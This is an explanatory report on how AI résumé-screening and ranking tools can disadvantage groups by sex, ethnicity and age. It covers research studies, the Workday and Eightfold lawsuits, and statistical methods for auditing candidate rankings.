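In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 public online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the sentence that named each person's occupation and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography.

With names and pronouns left in, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. If a recruiter used it to search for surgeons, the impact ratio for women would be 0.77. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. In other occupations too, recall was lower for whichever sex was in the minority. The larger women's share of an occupation, the higher their recall tended to be relative to men's (correlation 0.85).

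The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and forms of address such as "Mrs". This narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.74. They also trained models to predict a person's sex from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. The models were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother". Too many words correlated with sex for the researchers to delete them all.

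These classifiers are far simpler than current language models, and predicting an occupation is not the same as ranking applicants. The remaining gaps may also have a harmless cause, since men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different work. Even so, if the software fails to classify a female surgeon as a surgeon, she will not appear in a search for surgeons.

### Which women benefit from a fairness correction?

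One way to close such a gap is to set a lower threshold for women. Suppose the software counts a man as a surgeon at a probability of at least 0.50, and a woman at 0.40. A female surgeon who scores 0.45 now passes, but one who scores 0.35 still doesn't. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) used the same biographies to examine who benefits from such corrections.

Researchers trained a model to estimate from the text how likely the person was to be a woman. Among the women in each occupation, they measured whether a higher estimate went with a lower score for the correct occupation. They then correlated the results with the share of women in each occupation. A correlation near 1 means that writing typical of women lowers women's scores most in the occupations with the fewest women. They call this "social norm bias".

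| Classifier and correction | Gap in recall | Social norm bias | Social norm bias, job-related words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word counts, adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings, adversarial training | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, separate thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

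Separate thresholds eliminated the gap in recall but did not affect social norm bias, because they do not change the order of the women's scores. The women who benefit are therefore those whose biographies most resemble men's. In an example from Texas McCombs' *Algorithms for Hiring*, the software was less likely to identify female surgeons as surgeons if they used the word "empowerment", which it associated with women. Adversarial training, which discourages a model from making predictions that reveal sex, reduced social norm bias but left a gap in recall.

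The last column matters because some words are more common among men and also describe the job. When Cheng and colleagues excluded these words from their estimate of how feminine a text was, the link weakened for the older methods and disappeared for BERT, the most advanced model they tested. BERT may therefore have relied mostly on words that describe the occupation.

### Languages and hobbies on anonymised résumés

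Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested language models on résumés without names. They took 100 job adverts from Singapore that did not require a particular language or ethnicity, and had a language model write one résumé for each advert. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. A "Chinese male" version might list Mandarin and a chess club, and a "Malay female" version Malay and traditional dance. Including the originals, there were 4,100 résumés.

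Models could easily infer both ethnicity and gender. F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. When the researchers removed the additions step by step, Gemini 3 Flash could still identify ethnicity from languages alone, with an F1 of about 0.97. Identifying gender depended on the other details. F1 rose from 0.474 with languages only to 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

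Eighteen models then compared each version with the original résumé. A version scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. In occupations with a balanced mix of men and women, the average score was 0.648 for Chinese versions, 0.608 for Caucasian, 0.593 for Malay and 0.580 for Indian. Every group beat the original on average, so the added details helped all of them, but some more than others. Fifteen of the 18 models ranked Chinese men first in these occupations.

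In a second test, the models scored each résumé separately. On average, a group had a résumé with the top score in about 30% of jobs, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 percentage points. Male versions ranked above female ones in all four ethnic groups. Asking the models to explain their scores did not reliably reduce the gaps.

The activities could have indicated useful skills, as a robotics club might for an engineer. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a further test, using four models, in which only the languages differed. The Chinese version did best with all four, but its lead over the worst group ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. An employer's choice of model could greatly affect the size of the gap.

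The additions were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés probably reveal less. Newer models have also replaced those in the test. The gaps indicate how models can respond to such details but don't measure how often models discriminate in real hiring.

### Recovering a trait, using it and changing the ranking

Showing that software can work out someone's sex does not by itself show that it discriminates, though the two are easily confused. Recoverability, use and effect are separate claims. A trait is recoverable if a model can infer it from the résumé. A model uses the trait if its scores depend on that information and not just on the skills the same terms describe. There is an effect if a group's scores, ranks or selections change.

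| Evidence | Recoverable? | Used? | Effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's tool | Not reported | Probably, since it penalised "women's" | Reported, but without figures |
| Biographies without names or pronouns | Yes | Suggested, not proved | Yes, on recognising occupations |
| Biographies after separate thresholds | Yes | Not separated from job content for BERT | No gap in recall, but differences among women |
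| Singapore résumés | Yes | Not separated from the value of the languages or activities | Yes, on comparisons and scores |

A model can infer a trait from a résumé without the trait having much effect on the score. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) listed the same languages on every résumé. Models still identified the candidate's ethnic or cultural background in about 76% of cases, but scores barely differed between groups.

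A model can also use a trait without creating a gap. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns, their neural network gave the word "women" a larger attention weight, even in occupations where recall was about equal for men and women. An attention weight measures how much a word contributes to how the model processes a text. A large weight does not prove that the word changed a prediction, so the table lists this evidence as suggestive.

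Software can favor one group without inferring a candidate's sex, race or age. In the netball example, the model never estimates anyone's sex, but it still lowers women's scores more often than men's. Likewise, GPT-5 mini may have preferred Mandarin speakers because it treated Mandarin as a useful skill in Singapore, not because it inferred that they were Chinese. Listing Mandarin as a skill for candidates whose other details suggest a Malay or Indian background would help separate these explanations. If they gained as much as the Chinese candidates, the language itself would be the more likely cause.

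The direction of an effect also needs testing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models using names associated with Black and White Americans. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names, by 2.12 percentage points. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women's names. These tests used names rather than skills or titles, but they suggest that a model will not always repeat the best-known human bias.

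### Clues to age

Age is often easy to estimate. Someone who finished a first degree in 1991 is probably in their mid-fifties or older in 2026. Job dates give a similar answer if the employer hides the graduation date, and a list of eight job titles suggests a long career even without dates. Old software is a weaker clue. A bookkeeper who lists Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program from the 1980s, may be near retirement or may have worked for a company that was slow to replace it.

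Software can put older applicants at a disadvantage without estimating their age. If an accountant with 30 years' experience applies for the same clerk's job as Dana Keller, JobMatchAI's formula may lower the accountant's score for being too senior. Such a rule will affect older applicants more often, even if the software reads every date correctly. Nikhil D'Souza, a manager at an HR company in Dubai, said in The National's *Concern grows over AI ageism in recruitment* (2026) that AI may screen out experienced people because of graduation dates, years of experience or career patterns, though he was giving a practitioner's opinion rather than test results.

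The most direct test is in *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which changed applicants' details to signal, for example, an older White man. Models rated each applicant for a vacancy from 1 to 10. The further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant shifted the ratings against older applicants by an average of 0.075 points. This shift is small but could reorder applicants with close scores. Because it is measured relative to the raw models, it does not show how large the final bias was.

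Other evidence is mixed. *Over 45 and looking for a job?* (Blackham, 2026) describes research in which ChatGPT preferred younger employees. In *BiasLab* (2026), nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when asked whether organisations benefit more from hiring older or younger people. A model's stated opinion may differ from its scores, so the *BiasLab* result is weak evidence of how models rank candidates.

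Age may also affect men and women differently. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for people with male and female names, made the women 1.6 years younger on average, and then ranked them as less qualified. According to the news site DIGIT, the experiment covered nearly 40,000 résumés, and older men received the better ratings. The name influenced the age and experience ChatGPT put on each résumé, which differs from screening real applicants, whose histories are already fixed.

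None of these results separates the effects of dates, old software and long job histories. A test could list either an old or a current program with the same function for otherwise identical candidates, then vary the dates and the number of past jobs separately.

### When a revealing term is relevant to the job

Employers can't ignore every term that hints at a candidate's sex or ethnicity, because some of those terms are also relevant to the job. Cheng and colleagues found that the word "computer" was slightly more typical of men, but it is reasonable for software to use that word to identify software engineers. Speaking Mandarin may hint at a Singaporean's ethnicity, but it may also help an accounts clerk deal with suppliers.

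Cheng and colleagues counted a word as relevant to an occupation if both the women and the men in it used the word significantly more often than women and men in general. This test is reasonable for predicting whether someone is a surgeon, but less so for choosing a good surgeon. For example, golf would count as relevant if surgeons of both sexes mentioned it unusually often.

A more useful check for hiring would be whether a term predicts good work among women and among men separately. In the earlier example, netball doesn't predict better work within either group, so its weight comes entirely from its link with sex. Experience with SAP might predict better work in both groups, and an employer could then defend using it even if more men had it.

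But the check needs a good measure of job performance, and past hiring decisions are a poor one. If recruiters used to reject anyone with a career break, breaks would predict rejection among both women and men, whether or not they affected performance. A model trained on those decisions would learn to penalise breaks, and the group that takes more of them would lose more places.

Relevance also depends on how much of a skill the job requires. Keller's vacancy may reasonably require three years in accounts payable. But if people with 20 years' experience do the job no better than people with five, a formula that scores them differently helps distinguish candidates by age without helping to predict how well they would do the work.

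## What have the lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold shown?

Job applicants have sued two vendors over software that scores people by their titles and skills. In *Mobley v. Workday*, they allege that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, female, over 40 or disabled. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, they allege that Eightfold gave employers scores based on data that applicants could not see or correct. No court has found that either company's software misread a résumé or discriminated against anyone, but the court papers describe how the products work, partly in the vendors' own words.

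### What Workday's tools read

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and the case now concerns three tools that employers can switch on. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and from the application or résumé, then works out how well they match, according to a written answer from Workday that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). This resembles the older design that compares extracted terms.

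The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in April 2024. PPC Land quotes a letter that both sides sent the court in July 2025 about what Spotlight takes into account. Bot Mutiny summarises Workday's more recent description of all three.

| Tool | What it reads | What the employer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Skills in the posting and in the application or résumé | One of six labels: strong, good, fair, low, pending or unable to score |
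| Spotlight | Job title and description, locations of the job and the candidate, minimum or industry-specific experience, level and subject of education, and more | A measure of how well the application matches the vacancy |
| Fetch | Details of current employees and of past applicants who were unsuccessful | People who might suit a different vacancy |

If Candidate Skills Match missed some of Dana Keller's skills, her label might drop from "good" to "fair", and the recruiter would have no sign of the error. If the tool could not read her two-column résumé at all, the recruiter might see "unable to score", which would hint at a problem, but Workday does not explain in its answer when the tool uses that label. Spotlight uses more information, so other errors, such as misread job dates, could also affect it.

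These descriptions don't show how often the tools make such mistakes. The 2025 order gives no figures for recall or precision, or for the number of matching skills a "strong" label requires.

The plaintiffs originally alleged that another feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. They also alleged that it works with pymetrics, the vendor of hiring games. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but gave no evidence for this. Workday's brief of November 2026 lists only the three tools in the table as in dispute.

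### When is a software vendor liable?

US discrimination law mainly applies to employers, and Workday argued that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, and in July she allowed part of the new version to proceed. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she held a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional hiring task to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview.

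Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and exclude the older ones. The employer sets that rule, so a vendor whose software only applied it would not be liable as an agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does more, recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ruling did not establish that the software does this, because at this stage a judge asks only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations were true.

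Reading errors are hard to place on either side of this line. Suppose an employer requires three years in accounts payable and the software rejects Keller because it misread her job as logistics. The employer chose the requirement, but the vendor's software made the mistake. Lin did not discuss such cases in the 2025 order.

In the July 2024 ruling, Lin also dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The disparate impact claims remained. These concern disproportionate harm to a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

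Lin found these claims plausible partly because of the number and timing of Mobley's rejections. One rejection email arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. This suggests that a computer rejected him, but not necessarily because of an AI score. A computer can also reject someone within minutes for not meeting an employer's own requirement, such as holding a licence.

### The age claim

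In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt into. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined this phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

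Workday replied that nobody could meet this definition because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin cited Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match and wrote that a "low" label, for example, could count as a denied recommendation. She left the two sides to discuss whether "good" or "fair" could also count. An older applicant whose skills the software missed might therefore belong to the collective or not, depending on which labels the two sides counted.

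Workday also objected that many applicants lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs. Lin answered that people who want the court to stop a discriminatory practice need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply again. If a discriminatory tool moved an older applicant from 18th place to 53rd, she could ask the court to stop its use even if the employer would never have hired her. Her right to compensation might depend on her qualifications.

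The approval was designed to be easy to obtain. Lin applied a standard close to plausibility, and the approval's only direct effect was that potential members would be sent a notice inviting them to join. Workday warned that there could be hundreds of millions of potential members, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that the definition would exclude many of them, and that the size of an alleged wrong was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

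In July 2025 Lin added applicants whom Spotlight or Fetch had scored, ranked or screened. HR Dive reported that Workday had argued that only Candidate Skills Match should count because the scoring methods differ. Lin postponed that argument to a later stage, when the court would have more evidence.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this on March 6, 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants can pursue the age claim for now, though a higher court could still disagree with her.

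The March order also dismissed California-law claims by plaintiffs from outside the state, but allowed them to add facts and refile. After they did, Lin let the claims proceed on June 22. She reasoned that Workday could be liable under California law because it had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its headquarters there, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Applicants in other states and countries may therefore be able to sue the company under California law.

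In March, Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that the software could detect those conditions. In June, she let a claim proceed which alleged that Workday's tools can screen people out because of "proxy indicators" of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment. The plaintiffs make a similar argument about race, pointing to Mobley's résumé, which lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. None of these rulings established that the software used such clues. The plaintiffs have alleged that software can infer these traits from a résumé, but they still have to prove that the tools had an unequal effect.

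A court ruled that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects them, Law360 reported on June 1. Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs cannot check this claim against the test data, so they have to measure any group differences themselves.

Workday has published one analysis in *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*. At Workday's request, a firm called Secretariat compared outcome rates between demographic groups. The analysis covers Workday's deployment of Spotlight, so the results could differ for an employer with other applicants or settings. Outcome rates also don't measure how accurately the software read each group's titles or skills.

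### How strong is the evidence against Workday?

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Unlike the age collective, a class can include people who have not signed up. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the number of applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 at more than 356 million and the number of job offers at more than 27 million, according to a Reuters report that BIN 1230 summarises in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

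These totals amount to an offer for about 7.6% of applications. If Mobley had that chance each time and the decisions were independent, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 0.04%. But chances vary widely between people and jobs. For someone with a 2% chance each time, the probability would be 13%. A long run of rejections can therefore justify looking for discrimination but is weak evidence of it.

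Statistics on many applicants would be stronger evidence. The plaintiffs have hired an expert, but neither BIN 1230 nor Bot Mutiny reports the expert's figures. Workday told the court on November 10 that the expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is right, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, because a disparate impact claim requires both a significant difference between groups and proof that the practice caused it.

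They may be able to estimate age from graduation years and employment histories, which Lin wrote in 2025 would often be available. The same information could let software treat older applicants differently, and could also help show whether it did.

A higher rejection rate for older applicants wouldn't by itself show that the software misread their applications, because a smaller share of them might have had the required skills. Judge Lin acknowledged that Mobley might have trouble proving disparate impact because the collective includes both qualified and unqualified applicants, but she left that issue for later.

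In filings on November 10, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The company argues that "there is no evidence" its AI ever scored applications from the overwhelming majority of them. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed tools and nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply.

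This is a good argument against blaming the tools for every rejection, since by Workday's count fewer than one in five of these employers had turned any of them on. But the comparison is too coarse to show that the tools made no difference. Suppose older applicants get interviews from 4% of their applications when a tool is off and 2% when it is on. Someone who applies to ten employers with the tool off and ten with it on has a 66% chance of getting no interviews from the first group and an 82% chance of getting none from the second. More than half of such applicants would get no interviews from either group, even though the tool halved their chances wherever it was on.

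A missing score may also just mean that the plaintiffs don't have the records. In 2025 Workday confirmed that, if the customer agrees, it can look up the score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Those records could settle many of these disputes, at least for that tool.

Workday's other main defence is that its customers configure the tools and decide whom to reject. It adds that two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data. If Lin accepts that these differences matter more than what the tools have in common, applicants may have to sue one by one. In 2025 she provisionally took the opposite view, writing that one body of evidence could show how the system works and whether any harm came from employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms. She promised Workday a chance to prove otherwise.

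Both sides could be partly right about skill extraction. Employers that use Candidate Skills Match presumably rely on the same extractor, so evidence that it misses older applicants' skills would be relevant to all of them, even if some recruiters ignore the labels.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, to decide who can sue together, not whether the tools discriminate. The request to break up the collective was still pending when Mills reported on it in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* on November 25, 2026.

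### Eightfold's match score

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. Their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice argue in the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold's scores are a kind of background report, and that the company ignored the rules for such reports. The plaintiffs don't accuse Eightfold of favouring any group. Eightfold denies the allegations.

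Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a web address containing "eightfold.ai/careers". She got no interview. She alleges "upon information and belief" that Eightfold scored her, which means that she has reason to think so but has not seen a score.

The description of how the scoring works is better supported, because the complaint quotes Eightfold's own website, privacy policy and patent. The Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in increments of 0.5, and employers can sort candidates by it. According to the complaint, an Eightfold engineer described the calculation in three steps.

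1. The software computes embeddings of the vacancy and the candidate's profile. In the engineer's example, this allows it to see that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities.
2. It extracts more specific features, including skill overlap, title progression, seniority, and similarity to successful employees and the hiring manager.
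3. A model combines these features into a prediction. Eightfold trained it on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and vacancies whose outcomes were known.

The plaintiffs allege that, to assess title progression, the software compares the vacancy's title with the candidate's recent ones and predicts her future titles. They say it also considers how similar her past employers are to the hiring company and how likely she is to join a company like it.

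One misread title could affect several parts of a score. If the software classified Keller as a logistics coordinator, her recent title would match the accounts payable job less closely, and the software might predict that her next job would also be in logistics. The embeddings might reduce the effect if they captured the references to invoices and ledgers in her job description. The complaint doesn't give the feature weights, so outsiders can't calculate the effect.

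The half-point steps can hide some errors and magnify others. If the software rounds to the nearest step, a drop from 4.20 to 3.80 would leave Keller's displayed score at 4.0, but a drop from 3.80 to 3.70 would lower it to 3.5, which might put her behind everyone with a 4.0.

The plaintiffs quote marketing material in which Eightfold says that it learns from who got interviews, offers or jobs. A model trained on such decisions can repeat recruiters' preferences, as in the netball example, even if it reads every title correctly. But the plaintiffs do not try to show in their complaint that this happened.

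### Is a match score a consumer report?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law from 1970, also covers reports used in hiring. A "consumer report" can be any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if an employer will use it to decide whether to hire that person. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply such reports to others.

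Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold fits this definition. They allege that it adds data from sources such as LinkedIn and the programming site GitHub to what applicants submit, collects location data and internet activity, and sells employers an evaluation of each person. They cite the company's privacy policy as evidence that it uses LinkedIn and GitHub and infers people's abilities, attitudes and intelligence.

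In material that the complaint quotes, Eightfold instead describes the score as a match between a candidate and the requirements of one job, "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". A court might see such a product as a tool for sorting an employer's own applications, especially if the outside data played little part. The plaintiffs would reply that the law also covers evaluating information, and that Eightfold's model learned from other employers' data. In October 2026 the case was still testing whether these rules apply to AI scores, according to Mills in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

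### The right to correct a misread title

If the plaintiffs are right, employers would have to tell applicants about Eightfold's report in a separate document and get their permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, an employer would have to provide a copy and a chance to dispute errors, such as misread titles or skills. Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, disclose its sources on request and investigate complaints.

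Keller could use these rights without belonging to a disadvantaged group. A disparate impact claim like the one in *Mobley* would not help her if the parser misreads everyone equally often, because such a claim requires a difference between groups. The *Mobley* plaintiffs could win even if Workday's tools read every résumé correctly. An accurate score can still put a group at an unjustified disadvantage, and a right to correct data would not remedy that.

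Letting applicants correct their records would help only as far as they can see what is in them. If Keller's copy showed only "2.5", she would not know that the software had filed her job under logistics. She would need to see the title, dates and skills it had recorded. Some entries would also be hard to dispute. She can prove that she worked in accounts payable, but she cannot disprove a prediction about her next job title, because it is not yet true or false.

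If PayPal had filled a vacancy before an applicant received her report, fixing the title would help only with later applications. That could still be valuable, because the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate them for other jobs. But relying on corrections would leave applicants to find the errors, and those who write in a second language or apply for many jobs at once might find fewer of them.

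## How is a candidate ranking audited, and when does an audit mislead?

Auditors can check what the hiring software extracted, compare the results of real applicants, or change one detail of a résumé and see whether the result changes. Workday's published analysis of Spotlight, for example, compares outcome rates between groups. An audit misleads when people use it to answer a question it did not test.

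### What each kind of audit can detect

Suppose the software wrongly files Dana Keller's job under logistics. An auditor who compares the extracted titles, dates and skills with her résumé will find the mistake. By repeating this for many applicants, the auditor can calculate recall and precision for each group. This requires reliable answers to compare with, which can be hard to get, as with the InfoJobs labels.

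An outcome audit compares selection rates or ranks among real applicants. It can reveal effects that nobody thought to test for, but it doesn't show whether a gap comes from the software misreading applications or from a difference in qualifications.

A counterfactual test changes one attribute, such as a name, and keeps the rest of the résumé fixed. If the result changes consistently, the attribute caused the change.

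| Audit | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking extracted fields | Does the software read one group's résumés less accurately? | Whether the errors changed anyone's rank |
| Comparing real outcomes | Does one group do worse? | Why |
| Counterfactual test | Does this attribute change the result? | Effects of anything the auditor did not change, and how many real applicants they harm |

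Software can disagree with human raters for reasons other than misreading a résumé, so comparing their ratings is an imperfect check of how well it reads. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used 736 real résumés for 20 vacancies. Trained students and GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, rated each applicant's experience, skills, education and certificates from 1 to 5. The researchers then examined the ratings that differed by two points or more.

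The researchers recorded 595 reasons for the large disagreements, and 415 of them were differences in scoring standards. For example, if a job required no certificates, the students gave an applicant without any a 3, while GPT-4 gave a 1. In 35 cases, the model misinterpreted the advert or the résumé. It overlooked certificates because the applicant had listed them under another heading, such as education, in only five cases. Most of the large disagreements were therefore not reading errors, but the researchers did not examine smaller disagreements, which may have included more of these errors.

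### Measuring one ranked list

Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a job. Men rank first through eighth, and women rank ninth and tenth. The top ten includes 8 of the 60 men (13.3%) and 2 of the 40 women (5%), so the impact ratio is 0.375.

Skew at k compares a group's share of the top k places with a desired share. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it at LinkedIn as:

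skew at k = ln(share of the top k / desired share)

If the desired share is the women's share of applicants, their skew at 10 is ln(0.2/0.4), or −0.69. The men's is ln(0.8/0.6), or +0.29. Zero means that a group has exactly its desired share. (In a similar example, the paper gives ln 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

Skew depends on where the auditor cuts the list. Normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL) avoids this by comparing the groups' shares with the desired ones at every depth i:

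d(i) = Σ (group's share of the top i) × ln(group's share of the top i / desired share)

NDKL = [Σ d(i) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

The first sum runs over the groups and the others over the depths. The first eight places all go to men, so d is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, at each of those depths. It falls to 0.21 at ninth place and 0.09 at tenth. The weighted average is 0.46. No list can reach the perfect score of zero here, because the person in first place is either a man or a woman. A list of six men and four women, mixed as evenly as possible and starting with a man, scores about 0.12.

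Exposure estimates how much attention candidates get. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a common assumption that attention falls with the logarithm of the rank. A candidate at rank j has an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j), so first place gets 1, second 0.63 and tenth 0.29. A group's exposure is the average over its members. The eight listed men average 0.494 and the two women 0.295, a women-to-men ratio of 0.60.

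This ratio leaves out the 90 people who are not on the list. If the recruiter never sees them, their exposure is zero, and the averages over all applicants are 0.066 for men and 0.015 for women, a ratio of 0.22. An auditor who reports an exposure ratio therefore has to state which applicants it covers.

The measures also respond differently if the two women move from the bottom of the list to the top.

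| Measure | Women ranked 9th and 10th | Women ranked 1st and 2nd |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Women's skew at 10 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| NDKL | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Exposure ratio, people listed | 0.60 | 2.24 |
| Exposure ratio, all applicants | 0.22 | 0.84 |

The impact ratio and skew do not depend on the order within the top ten. NDKL does, but it does not show that the women went from last to first, because it counts too many women at the top as a deviation, just like too many men. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Researchers still use NDKL, for instance in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), but an auditor also needs skew or exposure to see which group is behind.

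The logarithm is only an assumption about what recruiters do. If a recruiter reads all ten résumés with equal care, the exposure ratio among the listed candidates is 1. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a more general version in which each position's weight is the share of users who examine it. An employer with records of which résumés its recruiters opened could base the weights on those instead.

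None of these measures takes qualifications into account. Singh and Joachims describe six applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking them by score puts all the men first. They say the women get 30% less exposure, but their formula gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is 45% less. The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher than the women's.

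*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) describes an adjustment that divides each group's exposure by its average relevance. In this example, the adjustment raises the ratio only from 0.55 to 0.57, because exposure falls much faster than relevance. The adjustment can also hide reading errors. If a parser misses some of the women's skills, their relevance scores drop, and the women appear to deserve less exposure.

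### Small samples and hidden gaps

An impact ratio of 0.375 looks severe, but ten places are too few to establish much. If someone had drawn the ten names at random from the 100 applicants, there would have been a 15% chance of getting two women or fewer. A common test divides the difference between the selection rates by its standard error:

z = (0.133 − 0.05) / √[0.10 × 0.90 × (1/60 + 1/40)] = 1.36

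Here 0.10 is the overall selection rate. Auditors usually want a z of at least 1.96, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and places, the impact ratio would still be 0.375, but z would be 4.3. An audit of a single vacancy may therefore miss a real problem or report one that is due to chance.

Pooling vacancies gives an audit a larger sample but can hide gaps within each job. For example, two jobs might each attract 100 men and 100 women. If the software selects 40 men and 20 women for the first job, and 20 men and 40 women for the second, it selects 60 of each overall. The pooled impact ratio is 1, although the ratio within each job is 0.5.

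Bommasani and colleagues found gaps in the pymetrics data that the overall figures hid. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of the positions tested individually showed adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. If the software had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed.

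The 10.6% already allows for the number of tests. An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will find some significant gaps by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter standard. Without it, the share would have been 17.6%.

Missing data limited this audit too. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race. They could test for adverse impact on Black applicants at only 772 of 1,746 positions. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the share of positions with a gap could be higher or lower among the positions they could not test.

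Missing demographic answers matter most when they are more common in one group, which *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes can happen. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass a filter, an impact ratio of 0.6. If half of the 70 rejected women leave the question about sex blank and everyone else answers it, the records include only 65 women, 30 of whom passed. The ratio rises to 0.92, and the software appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

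Auditors can instead guess the missing traits from names or dates, but wrong guesses mix the groups. If they mislabel 20% of each group in this example, the measured rates are 46% for men and 34% for women, and the ratio is 0.74. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) finds that such errors can badly undermine algorithms meant to make rankings fairer, and advises developers not to use inferred traits in these algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. The *Mobley* plaintiffs would face a similar problem if they estimated ages from résumés, although a graduation year probably indicates age better than a name indicates race.

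### Why tests with names give different answers

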